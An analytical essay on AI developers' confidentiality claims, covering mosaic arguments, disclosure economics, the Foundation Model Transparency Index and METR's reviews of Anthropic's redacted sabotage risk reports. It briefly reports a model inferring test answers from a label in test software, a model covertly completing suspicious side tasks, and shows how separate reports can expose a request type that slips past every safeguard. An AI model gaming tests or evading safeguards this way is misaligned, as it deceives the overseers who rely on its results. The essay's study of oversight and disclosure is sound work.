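David Pozen, then a student at Yale Law School, said in a 2005 radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, that the argument could extend to "pretty much anything", because any fact might matter to someone who has the right other facts. It is also nearly impossible to rebut, because the government doesn't have to identify the adversary or the other facts, and its opponent can't prove that no such adversary exists. Pozen worried that agencies would use the argument when they knew their case for secrecy was weak.

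Pozen considered *North Jersey Media* the worst example. The court had approved closing a whole class of hearings without looking at what each might reveal, and had said it could not see the mosaic itself. Pozen saw no reason judges should be worse at seeing it than anyone else. He argued that people always combine new information with what they already know, so courts should not treat these cases as special.

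Pozen agreed with the interviewer that judges should defer to experts, as long as they still check whether the threat is realistic. He knew of only one case under the Freedom of Information Act in which the government had used the mosaic argument and lost. A reporter had asked for summary statistics on the FBI's use of search warrants that allow agents to delay telling the target. The government claimed that adversaries could use the figures to adapt, but the court did its own analysis and ordered the figures released. Pozen acknowledged that the government wins most national-security cases anyway, so its record doesn't prove that judges are especially deferential to mosaic claims.

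The case for deferring to an AI developer is similar in one respect, because the developer knows its own secrets and has thought about how a competitor might discover them. But the developer also profits from keeping unflattering results private, and usually no judge reviews its decisions to withhold them.

### Five documents and 1,024 possibilities

Some arithmetic helps show how far Pozen's objection reaches. Suppose a developer's secret training method depends on ten yes-or-no choices, and a rival considers all 1,024 (2^10) possible methods equally likely. Over a year, the developer publishes five documents, each of which reveals two choices that the others don't. Each document therefore rules out three-quarters of the methods that were still possible.

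Information theorists measure this in bits, where one bit halves the number of possibilities. A document that leaves one in four possibilities gives two bits. Five such documents give ten bits, which is exactly enough to identify one method among 1,024. The last column of the table assumes that the rival tries the remaining methods in random order, at $1 million each, until it has run the right one. With *n* methods left, this takes (*n* + 1)/2 trials on average.

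| Documents published | Methods still possible | Bits learned | Average cost of finding the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 0 | $512.5 million |
| 1 | 256 | 2 | $128.5 million |
| 2 | 64 | 4 | $32.5 million |
| 3 | 16 | 6 | $8.5 million |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | $2.5 million |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | $1 million |

Each document gives two bits of information, whatever the order of publication. Pozen is right, at least, that the developer could truthfully say any of them helped to expose the secret, and that a critic couldn't show it was harmless.

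Which document does the most damage depends on the secret. Here the first saves the rival $384 million and the fifth saves only $1.5 million. A rival with $10 million to spend could afford to start after the third. With other secrets, the last document matters more. If the 1,024 possibilities were people who might be a CIA source, the source might be fairly safe while four candidates remained and in serious danger once only one did.

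Now suppose that the second document reveals the same two choices as the first in different words. The 256 methods that remain after the first document all fit the second, so the second rules out none and adds zero bits. The five documents together then give eight bits instead of ten and leave four possible methods. If the second document repeated only one of the choices, it would add one bit and leave 128 methods at that stage.

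How much a document reveals therefore depends on what its readers already know. A critic can sometimes prove a disclosure harmless by showing that rivals could already learn the same thing elsewhere, but only if the critic knows which other facts the developer is worried about. So Pozen's objection is decisive only against a claim that doesn't name those facts.

### Choosing which piece to withhold

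Governments have faced this problem when deciding whether to classify a collection of individually unclassified facts. Quist (1991), a classification officer at the American nuclear site Oak Ridge, argued in *Classification of Compilations of Information* that they generally shouldn't. He reasoned that an adversary can gather unclassified facts for itself, so if the collection gives away a secret, officials should have classified at least one of the facts in it. He compared protecting the secret to holding back one or more key pieces of a jigsaw.

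His main conclusion holds, because once all five documents are public, the secret is out even if nobody prints them side by side. But one of his supporting arguments is wrong. He reasoned that each unclassified fact does no damage, and that any number of zeros adds up to zero. Each of the five documents could be harmless alone, yet together they identify the method.

Courts haven't always followed this reasoning. Quist describes a 1982 case in which a reporter asked for the readiness ratings of the Army's 168 major combat units. An Army regulation described a single unit's ratings as unclassified, so the trial judge ordered the full list released, observing that different people could request the ratings one unit at a time. The appeals court reversed the order and accepted that the full list was secret.

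Quist's rule requires a developer to withhold at least one of the five documents, but not all five. In the example, withholding any one of them protects the secret equally well, because four methods remain in each case. The developer should therefore withhold the one the public needs least. If one is a safety report and another is a recruitment page that boasts about the company's engineering, it should withhold the recruitment page.

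### What rivals could work out

The commercial version of the mosaic argument is that a few published figures could let a rival infer how a developer built its model. Engineers often estimate the number of operations needed to train a model as *C* = 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training data.

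Suppose a developer announces that it used 6 × 10^25 operations to train a model. A rival buys access to the model and times it. Larger models tend to generate text more slowly on the same hardware, and the price gives a rough idea of what the model costs to run. From the speed and price, the rival guesses that the model has 200 billion parameters. Dividing 6 × 10^25 by six times 200 billion gives 50 trillion tokens, so the rival can estimate the amount of training data, which the developer never published. If the model also scores much better than others of similar size, the rival can infer that the developer has found a better method, though not what it is.

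Such estimates are rough because the developer may be selling at a loss or running unusually fast hardware, and many models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the model actually had 400 billion parameters, its training data would be 25 trillion tokens, half the rival's estimate.

In this calculation the developer can hide only the computing figure, because every customer can see the price and measure the speed. It has a plausible mosaic argument for withholding that figure or giving a range, but a much weaker one for withholding a score on a virology test, which isn't used in the calculation. The law also treats a clue differently from the secret itself. According to Hattingh, xAI can't prove an outright taking of its trade secrets merely by showing that California's training-data summaries would give rivals clues to them.

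Outsiders have rebuilt withheld AI work from public information. In 2019, two Brown University students made their own version of GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding its largest model. Cases involving secret training methods are harder to document, because a company that infers a rival's method has little reason to explain how. For example, outsiders can't tell how much the charts that OpenAI published with o1 helped DeepSeek build R1.

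In one smaller case, interim versions of an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, inferred part of the answer from a label in OpenAI's test software. Almost anyone reviewing that software for secrets would have thought the label harmless.

### Three reports that reveal one gap

The same thing can happen with dangerous information. Suppose a developer sorts dangerous requests into 12 kinds and has three safeguards: a filter on questions, a filter on answers, and staff who review suspicious accounts. Three organisations each publish a report on one safeguard.

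| Safeguard | Who reports on it | Kinds of request it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Question filter | The developer | 2, 5, 7 and 11 |
| Answer filter | A government institute | 3, 5 and 9 |
| Staff review | A university team | 1, 5, 10 and 12 |

Each report describes weaknesses that at least one other safeguard usually covers. An attacker who reads all three learns that kind 5 gets past every safeguard. None of the three organisations could have seen this from its own results.

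The organisations can avoid this by publishing how many kinds of request each safeguard misses (four, three and four out of 12) and telling only the developer which ones. The developer can then announce that one kind gets past all three. The public learns how serious the problem is, while an attacker still has 12 kinds to try. However, somebody has to compare the reports before publication. The developer is the obvious choice because it runs all three safeguards, but it might use the opportunity to delay criticism.

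Quist wanted officials to assume that any reader of a document was an expert who knew everything already published on the subject. That was a cautious assumption in 1991, when a specialist could spend months in a library piecing the information together. It is more realistic now that an AI model can read and compare thousands of documents. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, built working attacks from a list of publicly known Linux flaws. Developers therefore can't rely on related disclosures being too scattered for anyone to combine.

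### Critics build mosaics too

People who check developers' claims also combine separate disclosures. Suppose a system card states that a filter blocks 96% of dangerous requests, and a separate report states that it blocked 48,000 of them in March. Assuming the filter performed as well in use as in the test, a checker can calculate that it faced about 50,000 dangerous requests that month and let through about 2,000, though the developer published neither number.

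Reuters did something similar on a larger scale when it reviewed documents on distillation by Chinese companies. Its review gave outsiders some evidence that didn't come from the American companies or their government.

A critic often needs fewer disclosures than a rival does. The rival in the earlier example needed all five documents to identify the training method, but a critic may need only two statements that contradict each other. If a system card reports six weeks of testing on the finished model, and an engineer says in a conference talk that training ended three weeks before release, one of those statements is wrong.

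Withholding figures reduces scrutiny disproportionately. Ten published figures form 45 pairs, each of which might expose an inconsistency. If the developer withholds five figures, only ten pairs are left. The figures in most pairs will be unrelated, but a critic can't find out which pairs are related if half the figures are missing.

Lawyers have also used the mosaic argument against the government. In *Klayman v. Obama*, a federal judge accepted that the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records could reveal "an entire mosaic" of a person's life, even though each record revealed little. Just Security argues that if this reasoning justifies official secrecy, it should also support people's privacy. Similarly, a developer that uses the argument to withhold results should accept that critics could have learned something important from those results.

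### What a sound mosaic claim must specify

American classification rules are meant to stop officials from making vague claims of this kind. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) allowed them to classify a collection of unclassified facts only if together the facts revealed a connection that they did not reveal individually and that met the normal standard for secrecy. The order also forbade classifying information to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2010), which put the order into practice, required officials to be able to defend a challenged decision in writing and to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause.

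A developer could follow a similar rule by specifying the other pieces of information, who holds them, what a reader could infer from them, and what the new item adds. The table applies these conditions to two figures from the earlier examples.

| | Exact amount of training compute | Number of kinds of request the question filter misses |
|---|---|---|
| The other pieces | The model's speed and price | The totals for the other two safeguards |
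| Who holds them | Any customer | Anyone who reads the reports |
| The inference | Roughly how much training data the developer used | Roughly how good the safeguards are |
| What the new item adds | The only missing number in the calculation | Nothing about which requests get through |

The claim about compute is plausible, although a reviewer might decide that a range would protect the secret. The claim about the filter fails because an attacker couldn't use the inference to identify a particular request to try.

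Each condition rules out a different kind of bad claim. If the developer has to name the other pieces, a reviewer can check whether the new item merely repeats them. If it has to say who holds them, it can't rely on a piece that exists only in its own confidential files, unless it expects that piece to leak. Having to write out the inference exposes claims in which the pieces don't lead to the secret. And if the developer has to say what the new item adds, it can't attribute to that item what the public pieces already reveal.

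A detailed claim may give the secret away, as the Supreme Court warned in *Sims*. If the developer publicly explains exactly how its compute figure would expose its training data, it helps the rival infer that data. It can instead give the full explanation to an external reviewer in confidence and tell the public only that it has made a mosaic claim. The judges in *Halkin* used a stricter version of this arrangement, in which the trial court read the government's evidence in private and the plaintiffs' lawyers never saw it.

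The reviewer should also reassess the claim when new information comes out. If a former employee reveals how much data the developer used, withholding the compute figure no longer protects that secret, and the developer would need another reason to keep the figure private.

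## How to tell a genuine claim from a pretext

A confidentiality claim is a pretext if the developer's stated reason is not its real one. For example, a developer might say that a test result would help attackers when it is actually worried about losing customers. Motives are often mixed, because the same passage can be both dangerous and embarrassing. A workable test is whether the developer would publish the passage if the stated danger disappeared. Outsiders can seldom test this directly, so they have to infer the answer from what the developer publishes, what it withholds and what comparable companies do.

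### Why silence should look like bad news

In 1981, Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) independently showed that companies may reveal almost everything even when no law requires it.

Suppose three companies sell AI models that look alike to customers. Each has tested its model for safety, and one got a good result, one a middling result and one a poor result. If customers knew the results, they would pay $9, $6 and $3 a month, respectively. A company may publish its result or stay silent, but it can't publish a false one.

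| Who has published so far | What customers pay for an unreported model | Who gains by publishing next |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $6, the average of $9, $6 and $3 | The company with the good result, which gets $9 instead of $6 |
| The good company | $4.50, the average of $6 and $3 | The middling company, which gets $6 instead of $4.50 |
| The good and middling companies | $3 | Nobody, because customers can tell that the last model is the poor one |

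Economists call this process unravelling. Customers work out from a company's silence that its result is poor. The same happens with a hundred levels of quality, because the best of the silent companies always gains by disclosing its result.

The argument assumes that every company has a result and that customers know it does. It also assumes that publishing has no downside for the company, that customers can trust what they read, and that they reason about silence as they do in the table. AI developers publish far less than the theory predicts, so at least one of these assumptions must be false for them. Whether a developer's silence is innocent or suspicious depends on which assumptions are false.

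### Two reasons why unravelling stops

In *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), Robert Verrecchia dropped the assumption that publishing is free. Suppose publishing a result also gives competitors useful details of the company's test, which costs the company $2 a month for each customer. The good company still publishes, because $9 minus $2 is more than the $6 it would get by staying silent. The middling company would get $4 by publishing and $4.50, the price customers pay for an unreported model, by staying silent. It therefore stays silent, and the unravelling stops. If the cost were only $1, the middling company would publish too. If it were more than $3, no company would.

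The middling and poor companies can both truthfully say that publication would help their competitors. The middling company would publish if that danger disappeared, but the poor company would still have nothing to gain from publishing, so its claim is a pretext even though the danger it cites is real.

Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), considered cases where outsiders don't know whether a company has anything to disclose. Suppose there are 12 companies, and six of them never tested their models, which are worth $6 on average. Of the other six, two got good results, two middling and two poor, and the models with poor results are worth $3 each. The companies with good and middling results publish. The models of the eight that stay silent are worth $5.25 on average. A company with a poor result therefore gets $5.25 by staying silent instead of $3 by publishing,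 because customers can't tell it from a company that never ran the test.

In AI, publishing a test method can help a competitor. Many safety tests are also optional, so a missing result may only mean that nobody ran the test. This doubt is easier to remove than the competitive risk. A developer could list the tests it ran without publishing the results, or a law could require particular tests. Readers would then have better grounds for asking about a missing score.

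### How much silence should change a reader's mind

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous and 800 are safe. Developers don't report on 70% of the dangerous models, because the results are bad, or on 10% of the safe ones, for ordinary reasons such as lack of time. That leaves 140 dangerous models and 80 safe ones without reports. The chance that a model without a report is dangerous is therefore 140 out of 220, or about 64%, compared with 20% for all models.

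Now suppose that genuine secrecy keeps half of the safe models unreported. That leaves 400 unreported safe models. The chance that an unreported model is unsafe is then 140 out of 540, or about 26%, so silence barely changes the reader's estimate.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem:

P(dangerous | silent) = P(silent | dangerous) × P(dangerous) / P(silent)

Here P(silent) is the share of all models that go unreported, which is 22% in the first case and 54% in the second. The result depends mainly on how much more often developers stay silent about dangerous models than about safe ones, which is 7 to 1 in the first case and 1.4 to 1 in the second. Genuine secrecy might also stop developers from reporting some dangerous models they would otherwise have reported. If it blocked the same share of these reports for dangerous and safe models, the unreported share of dangerous models would rise from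 70% to about 83%, and the chance that an unreported model is dangerous would be about 29% instead of 26%.

A critic and a defender of the same developer can therefore agree on the theory and still disagree about what the developer's silence means, because they estimate differently how often a developer with a safe model would withhold the same item. Careless claims of confidentiality make silence less suspicious, just as genuine ones do. If companies with nothing to hide mark results confidential out of habit, as many chemical companies seem to have done, they help the companies that do have something to hide.

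### How readers treat silence in practice

Unravelling also requires sceptical readers, and an experiment suggests that many people aren't sceptical enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a simple disclosure game. In a game of this kind, a sender might see a number from 1 to 5 and either show it to a receiver or leave it blank. The receiver then guesses the number and earns more for an accurate guess, while the sender earns more for a high guess. If receivers were fully sceptical, they would treat a blank as a 1, so a sender with a 2 would do better to show it.

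Jin and colleagues found that senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much a sender withheld was closely related to what the sender said they expected receivers to do, and these expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were too trusting about what they had not been shown, so senders were right to expect that withholding information would benefit them.

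A player in a laboratory can learn after a few rounds that blanks usually mean low numbers. Readers of system cards lack that feedback, because a withheld safety result may never become public. But the players had no trade secrets to protect and no attackers to worry about, so a reader who gives a real company some benefit of the doubt may be allowing for the genuine secrecy in the 26% calculation.

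### What companies hid from their investors

Motives for secrecy are hard to study because researchers normally can't see what companies withheld. A change in American accounting rules in the late 1990s let researchers see some of it. Companies have to report profits separately for their main lines of business, or segments, but the old rules let managers combine segments rather freely. The new rules required companies to report the segments they used internally and to restate earlier figures the same way. Researchers could then compare the old and new reports to see which segments managers had hidden.

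Which segments a company hides can suggest its motive. A company that fears competition would likely hide its unusually profitable segments, since those would attract rivals, while one that wants to conceal poor management would likely hide its weak ones.

Philip Berger and Rebecca Hann, in *Segment Profitability and the Proprietary and Agency Costs of Disclosure* (2007), found evidence that managers had hidden segments with relatively low profits, which fits a wish to conceal poor results. They found mixed evidence that managers hid segments to keep information from competitors. Christine Botosan and Mary Stanford, in *Managers' Motives to Withhold Segment Disclosures* (2005), had instead found that companies claiming to have only one segment hid profitable operations in industries with less competition than their main business.

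The disagreement suggests that both motives are real, and that neither the industry's defenders nor its critics should assume that one motive explains everything. The method is useful for AI too. We would expect developers who mainly fear being copied to withhold recipes, whether or not the recipes are impressive, and developers who mainly fear embarrassment to withhold bad results, even those that no competitor could use.

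### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has the best comparative data on what AI developers withhold. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company disclosed the computing power behind its main model. The average score on this annual index fell to 40 out of 100. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then reply, which raised their scores by about 10 points on average.

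The results fit both motives. Companies scored lowest on information a competitor could copy or use, earning only 15% of the available points for the properties of their training data and 26% for computing. But they also earned only 32% for risks, which include test results that would be of little use to a competitor. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and Anthropic settled one such lawsuit for $1.5 billion. A developer might therefore call its data sources a trade secret when it is mainly worried about being sued.

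Some evidence suggests that demanding customers can start the unravelling. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers need to know about data and risks because they take on some of the risk. But four companies are a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all ranked between fourth and eighth. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

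The index has weaknesses as a measure of secrecy. Only seven of the companies filled in their own reports, and those companies scored about twice as high as the other six, partly because they could supply information that wasn't public before. For the other six, the researchers also used an AI agent to search for disclosures. On average, the agent found information on 13 items per company that the human team had missed, and missed information on eight that the team had found. Some information that seems undisclosed is therefore public but hard to find. The scores also cover only models that were current in May 2025.

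### Five signs of a pretext

A sign is useful if companies with something to hide show it much more often than companies with a genuine reason. Each of the five signs in the table can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Why it suggests a pretext | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes good results and withholds bad ones of the same kind | Competitors could copy the test method from either | A bad result may show attackers where to look |
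| Competitors publish the same item without visible harm | The stated danger looks exaggerated | Competitors may have less to lose, or the harm may be hard to see |
| The developer has already shown the item to customers or investors | It has accepted that outsiders may see it | They may have signed confidentiality agreements |
| The developer refuses a narrower redaction | A smaller cut would have dealt with the stated danger | Several partial answers may together give away the whole |
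| The stated reason changes | The developer may be looking for a reason that people will accept | The facts may have changed |

### Good results without the bad ones

Twelve of the 13 companies in the index published capability test results, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their models' risks before release and published the results when the models came out. Wan and colleagues explain that capability scores help to sell a model, whereas risk results could invite lawsuits. This looks like selective disclosure, which means publishing a given kind of information only when it is favourable, although capability and risk results aren't quite the same kind. A company would also fail the index's item on risk tests if it had run none, which is Dye's problem, or if it had published them late, as Google did with Gemini 2.5.

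Eight companies listed the safeguards they had trained into their models, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published measurements of how well these worked. A list of safeguards probably gives a competitor more ideas than a success rate does, so fear of copying can't easily explain why the other five published only the list. They may never have measured the success rate, which would be a different failing from withholding it.

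Publishing reassuring results in detail and alarming ones only in outline is a less reliable sign of pretext for biological and chemical tests. A developer that follows the Frontier Model Forum's guidance in good faith will do this, and so would one that wanted to hide bad news. A reader needs other evidence to tell them apart.

A missing figure can also turn out to be good, so its absence doesn't prove that it is bad. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview left out the model's false-alarm rate, but the rate proved to be low, at least among the findings that outside security firms checked.

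### What competitors publish

IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, were the only companies in the index to disclose how much computing power they used and what their models cost, and neither seems to have been harmed by it. IBM put the cost of a Granite 3 model at $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for finding good training settings, $2 million for the final training run and $2 million for later training and experiments. Writer put the cost of its model at $7–8 million.

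Other developers' disclosure of their computing power is weak evidence that a company such as Google or OpenAI is using secrecy as a pretext. Wan and colleagues note that developers disclose least about the models thought to have used the most computing power. This is consistent with a genuine trade secret, because competitors would learn more from the computing budget of a leading model than from that of a small one. DeepSeek is a somewhat better comparison, since its R1 model competed with OpenAI's reasoning models. DeepSeek disclosed the length of the final training run, the hardware and how it divided computing power among its teams. But a company trying to catch up may gain more from publicity than a leader does.

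The comparison is more informative for risk results. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs at release, while their direct competitors Google, Meta and xAI did not. A company would need an unusual reason to consider such results too sensitive to publish when two leading competitors had published theirs.

Security claims can also be compared across companies. Eight companies described how they protect their model weights from theft. Anthropic and Google were among them, though both cited security as a reason for withholding other items. Wan and colleagues conclude that developers can describe such protections in general terms with little or no loss of security. This counts against a claim that a company can say nothing about its protections, but a detailed description could still be unsafe.

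One company that declined to take part in the index said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for businesses that sell to other businesses. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses.

Researchers can also compare what a company discloses now with what it disclosed before. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power. In 2025, it did not name a provider, although nine of the 13 companies did. AI21 Labs disclosed that it trained one model on 1.2 trillion tokens, then withheld the figure for the next. Since the earlier disclosure doesn't seem to have harmed either company, the change needs an explanation. A new supplier's contract, for example, or a training method the company had not used before could justify it.

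### Who has already seen the item

Outsiders seldom know what a developer has told its customers or investors, so they usually learn about this sign through a lawsuit or a leak. In one of the chemical cases, the company had already given the union the study whose details it called confidential. No equally clear AI example is on record. Readers also can't tell how many outsiders get special access to the models, since only Amazon and IBM disclosed rough numbers.

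Trade secrecy can be a good reason not to publish information, but it is a weak reason to refuse an external reviewer who offers to sign a confidentiality agreement, because information can stay a trade secret after a company shares it privately. If a developer has shown its test methods to 30 customers but refuses to show them to one independent laboratory, fear of a leak is unlikely to be the whole reason. Stanford HAI reports that IBM alone lets outsiders such as auditors examine its training data, which shows that wider access is possible.

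### Asking for less

A critic can come closest to testing a claim directly by proposing a narrower redaction that removes the stated danger and seeing whether the developer still refuses. If the developer says an exact figure would help competitors, the critic can ask for a range. If the developer says a file format would help attackers, the critic can ask for the failure rate without the format.

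Wan and colleagues also made their request easier for companies across the industry. After talking to companies, they asked for only the five largest sources of each type of training data, instead of every source. They also generally gave companies the point if a contract forbade disclosure, provided the company was clear about the contract. These changes removed two common objections, the burden of listing everything and the duty to a partner. Most companies still didn't answer, and only IBM disclosed the sources of the data it licensed, although journalists had reported widely on licensing deals at other companies.

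AI21 Labs's disclosures show that rounding is practical. In 2024, the company disclosed training a model on 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips. For its next model, it disclosed "about 1,500 processors", split roughly 60 to 40 between the two makers. Readers could still judge the scale of the training, while competitors learned less.

Google gave a more detailed reason for withholding its computing figure. It argued that the number, together with the model's size, its architecture and a summary of its training data, could "give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach". This is a fairly good mosaic claim because it names the other pieces. But Google also earned no points for disclosing its model's size or architecture, so it was withholding several of the pieces it feared competitors would combine. The answer quoted by Wan and colleagues also doesn't explain why a range would be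 unsafe.

A developer can reasonably refuse to narrow a claim if critics keep asking it to. Suppose it gives a range for its computing power, and critics then ask which half of the range contains the figure. Once it has answered four such questions, the range is one-sixteenth as wide. The developer can avoid this by giving one range and explaining that it won't narrow it further, which is quite different from refusing to give any range.

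### When the reason changes

The clearest AI case is OpenAI's policy of hiding its models' reasoning, which it defended partly on competitive grounds in 2024 and mainly on safety grounds in 2026. The policy stayed much the same while the main reason OpenAI gave for it changed, as one would expect if the company wanted to keep the policy whatever the reason.

However, GPT-6 Astra is far better at hacking than o1 was, so a safety reason that would have been weak for o1 could be sound for Astra. OpenAI had also been open about its competitive motive from the start, and a company inventing a pretext would probably have left that out. The change of reason is therefore weak evidence of a pretext. It would be more suspicious if the only thing that had happened in between was that somebody had refuted the old reason.

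A reason can also be so general that nobody can refute it. For 27 of the 100 items in the index, Anthropic gave the same answer, that the information was "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". This is probably true of some of the 27, but a reader can't tell which. A judge may also reject a claim made in such general terms, as happened to xAI in its case against California. Google's reasons were more useful to critics because they differed from item to item. For instance, it said that the industry had no standard method of reporting environmental figures, and a critic can answer that by proposing one.

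### Combining the signs

Several weak signs of a pretext can add up to a strong case. Suppose that one confidentiality claim in four is a pretext, and that each sign is three times as common with a pretext as with a genuine claim. One sign then raises the chance of a pretext from 25% to 50%, a second independent sign raises it to 75%, and a third to 90%. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured how often the signs accompany pretexts in AI.

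Signs of a pretext often share a cause. A cautious legal department might, out of habit, hold back bad results, refuse to narrow its redactions and use the same stock sentence for every item, so seeing all three is little more evidence of a pretext than seeing one. A reader can look for signs that a cautious lawyer would not produce, such as detailed publication of a flattering result from the same test. External reviewers who can see the withheld text, as the evaluation organisation METR could with Anthropic's redactions, don't have to rely on such signs.

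## What reviewers found when they read the withheld passages

Few outsiders have read what an AI developer withheld and then published a judgment on it. Most of the evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports after reading material that the public couldn't see. In the two reviews that judged individual redactions most closely, METR thought Anthropic's choices were mostly reasonable. But some of the information that changed METR's mind had never been in the reports, so nothing marked it as missing.

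### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic's current policy on risk reports, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. At least 200 employees receive the full text of each report, all staff with regular clearance receive a minimally redacted version, and the public gets a third version. Until then, Anthropic had promised the full text to everyone with regular clearance. It changed this because some information may be both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to circulate in a growing company.

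Anthropic marks each redaction in the public version and aims to give a brief reason for it, usually one of the four grounds in its policy. It warns that the reason will often be "very high-level".

Outside review is mandatory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that someone with only the public version can't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the board, the executive responsible for the policy and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can each decide that a report is significantly redacted. Employees who have read the full text can object if they think it is.

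A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. This can happen if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of AI's own contribution, and seems likely to accelerate further. For example, if a developer normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods each year, its effective compute, the product of the two, grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would make two years' progress in one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

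Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of any risk report. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

Reviewers under these rules see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them. They may not reveal confidential intellectual property, national-security matters, or proprietary details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. Otherwise they may publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct.

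### METR's four criteria

In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to judge its redactions by four criteria, and the current policy sets the same criteria for all full reviews. The table applies them to the earlier invented example, in which a developer reports that a biology filter failed in 12 of 300 attempts but redacts the file format that got past the filter.

| Criterion | What the reviewer asks | Answer in the example |
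|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of information did the developer remove, and how much? | One phrase about a file format |
| Justification | Does the stated reason fit the removed text? | Yes, because the format could help an attacker |
| Balance | Is the cut reasonable, given the developer's interests and the public's? | Yes, because the failure rate is still there |
| Materiality | Does the removed text bear on any point where the reviewer disagrees with the report? | No, unless the reviewer doubts that the repair worked |

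The materiality criterion covers only disagreements. But a reviewer may agree with a report because of a redacted number, and the public, who can't see the number, then has less reason to agree. METR encountered this problem in its first review and answered the broader question of which redactions mattered to its assessment.

### The pilot review of October 2025

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, for instance by spoiling safety research or poisoning the training data of later models. METR received the full draft in August, along with the planned redactions and their replacement text.

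The redactions were fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filters its training data, how it trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic cited commercial sensitivity and the risk of misuse, and METR agreed that these reasons applied to the removed text. METR thought publishing the text would have done little for transparency or safety and might have done harm. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred.

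Two of the withheld items mattered to METR's review. One was an estimate of how much effective compute had grown for Opus 4, which METR needed to judge whether the model could be dramatically more capable than an earlier one, Claude Sonnet 3.7. The other was details about how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR relied on redacted information when it agreed that the report's conclusion also covered Opus 4.1.

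METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this material for the public. The final version disclosed that Anthropic had shared the estimate and the details, but it kept the redactions, which METR considered appropriate. METR couldn't directly verify the compute estimate and had to take it partly on trust, so readers are relying on METR's judgment of a figure it couldn't fully check.

### Five redactions in March 2026

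METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined a similar report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had removed five passages and gave a reason for each in a footnote, citing intellectual property for four and public safety for one.

METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. It would have labelled the fifth passage "public safety and operational security", because the text also concerned Anthropic's own security. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside.

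These are small faults, and METR reported that the redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions. The wrong label could still matter in a legal dispute. California's redaction rule, for example, covers trade secrets but doesn't mention commercial sensitivity, so a developer would have to show that a commercially sensitive passage was a trade secret or justify the redaction on another ground.

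### What METR learned outside the reports

METR also asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 report. Several of the answers changed METR's judgments, and the answers contained information that was missing even from the unredacted version. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included this information in the report, so its favourable verdict on the five redactions doesn't cover it.

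Some of the withheld passages were reassuring. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for anything that might reward a model for seeking power. METR first thought the report gave too little information about this scan and called this a significant issue. Anthropic then supplied more results and disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Staff had done a basic check of those tasks and found nothing that seemed more worrying than in the others. METR reduced its objection to a minor one, and it dropped two other minor objections after receiving private explanations.

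Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing a suspicious side task when told to do so. In another answer, it told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained mistakes nobody had noticed.

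Private information also weakened Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, to make dangerous goals very unlikely. After learning more about the changes in scale and training, and running its own tests, METR thought the differences might be too large for the earlier model's behaviour to provide much reassurance. METR had to reword this point before publication because the first version revealed too much about the changes, and readers can't see all the evidence behind its doubts.

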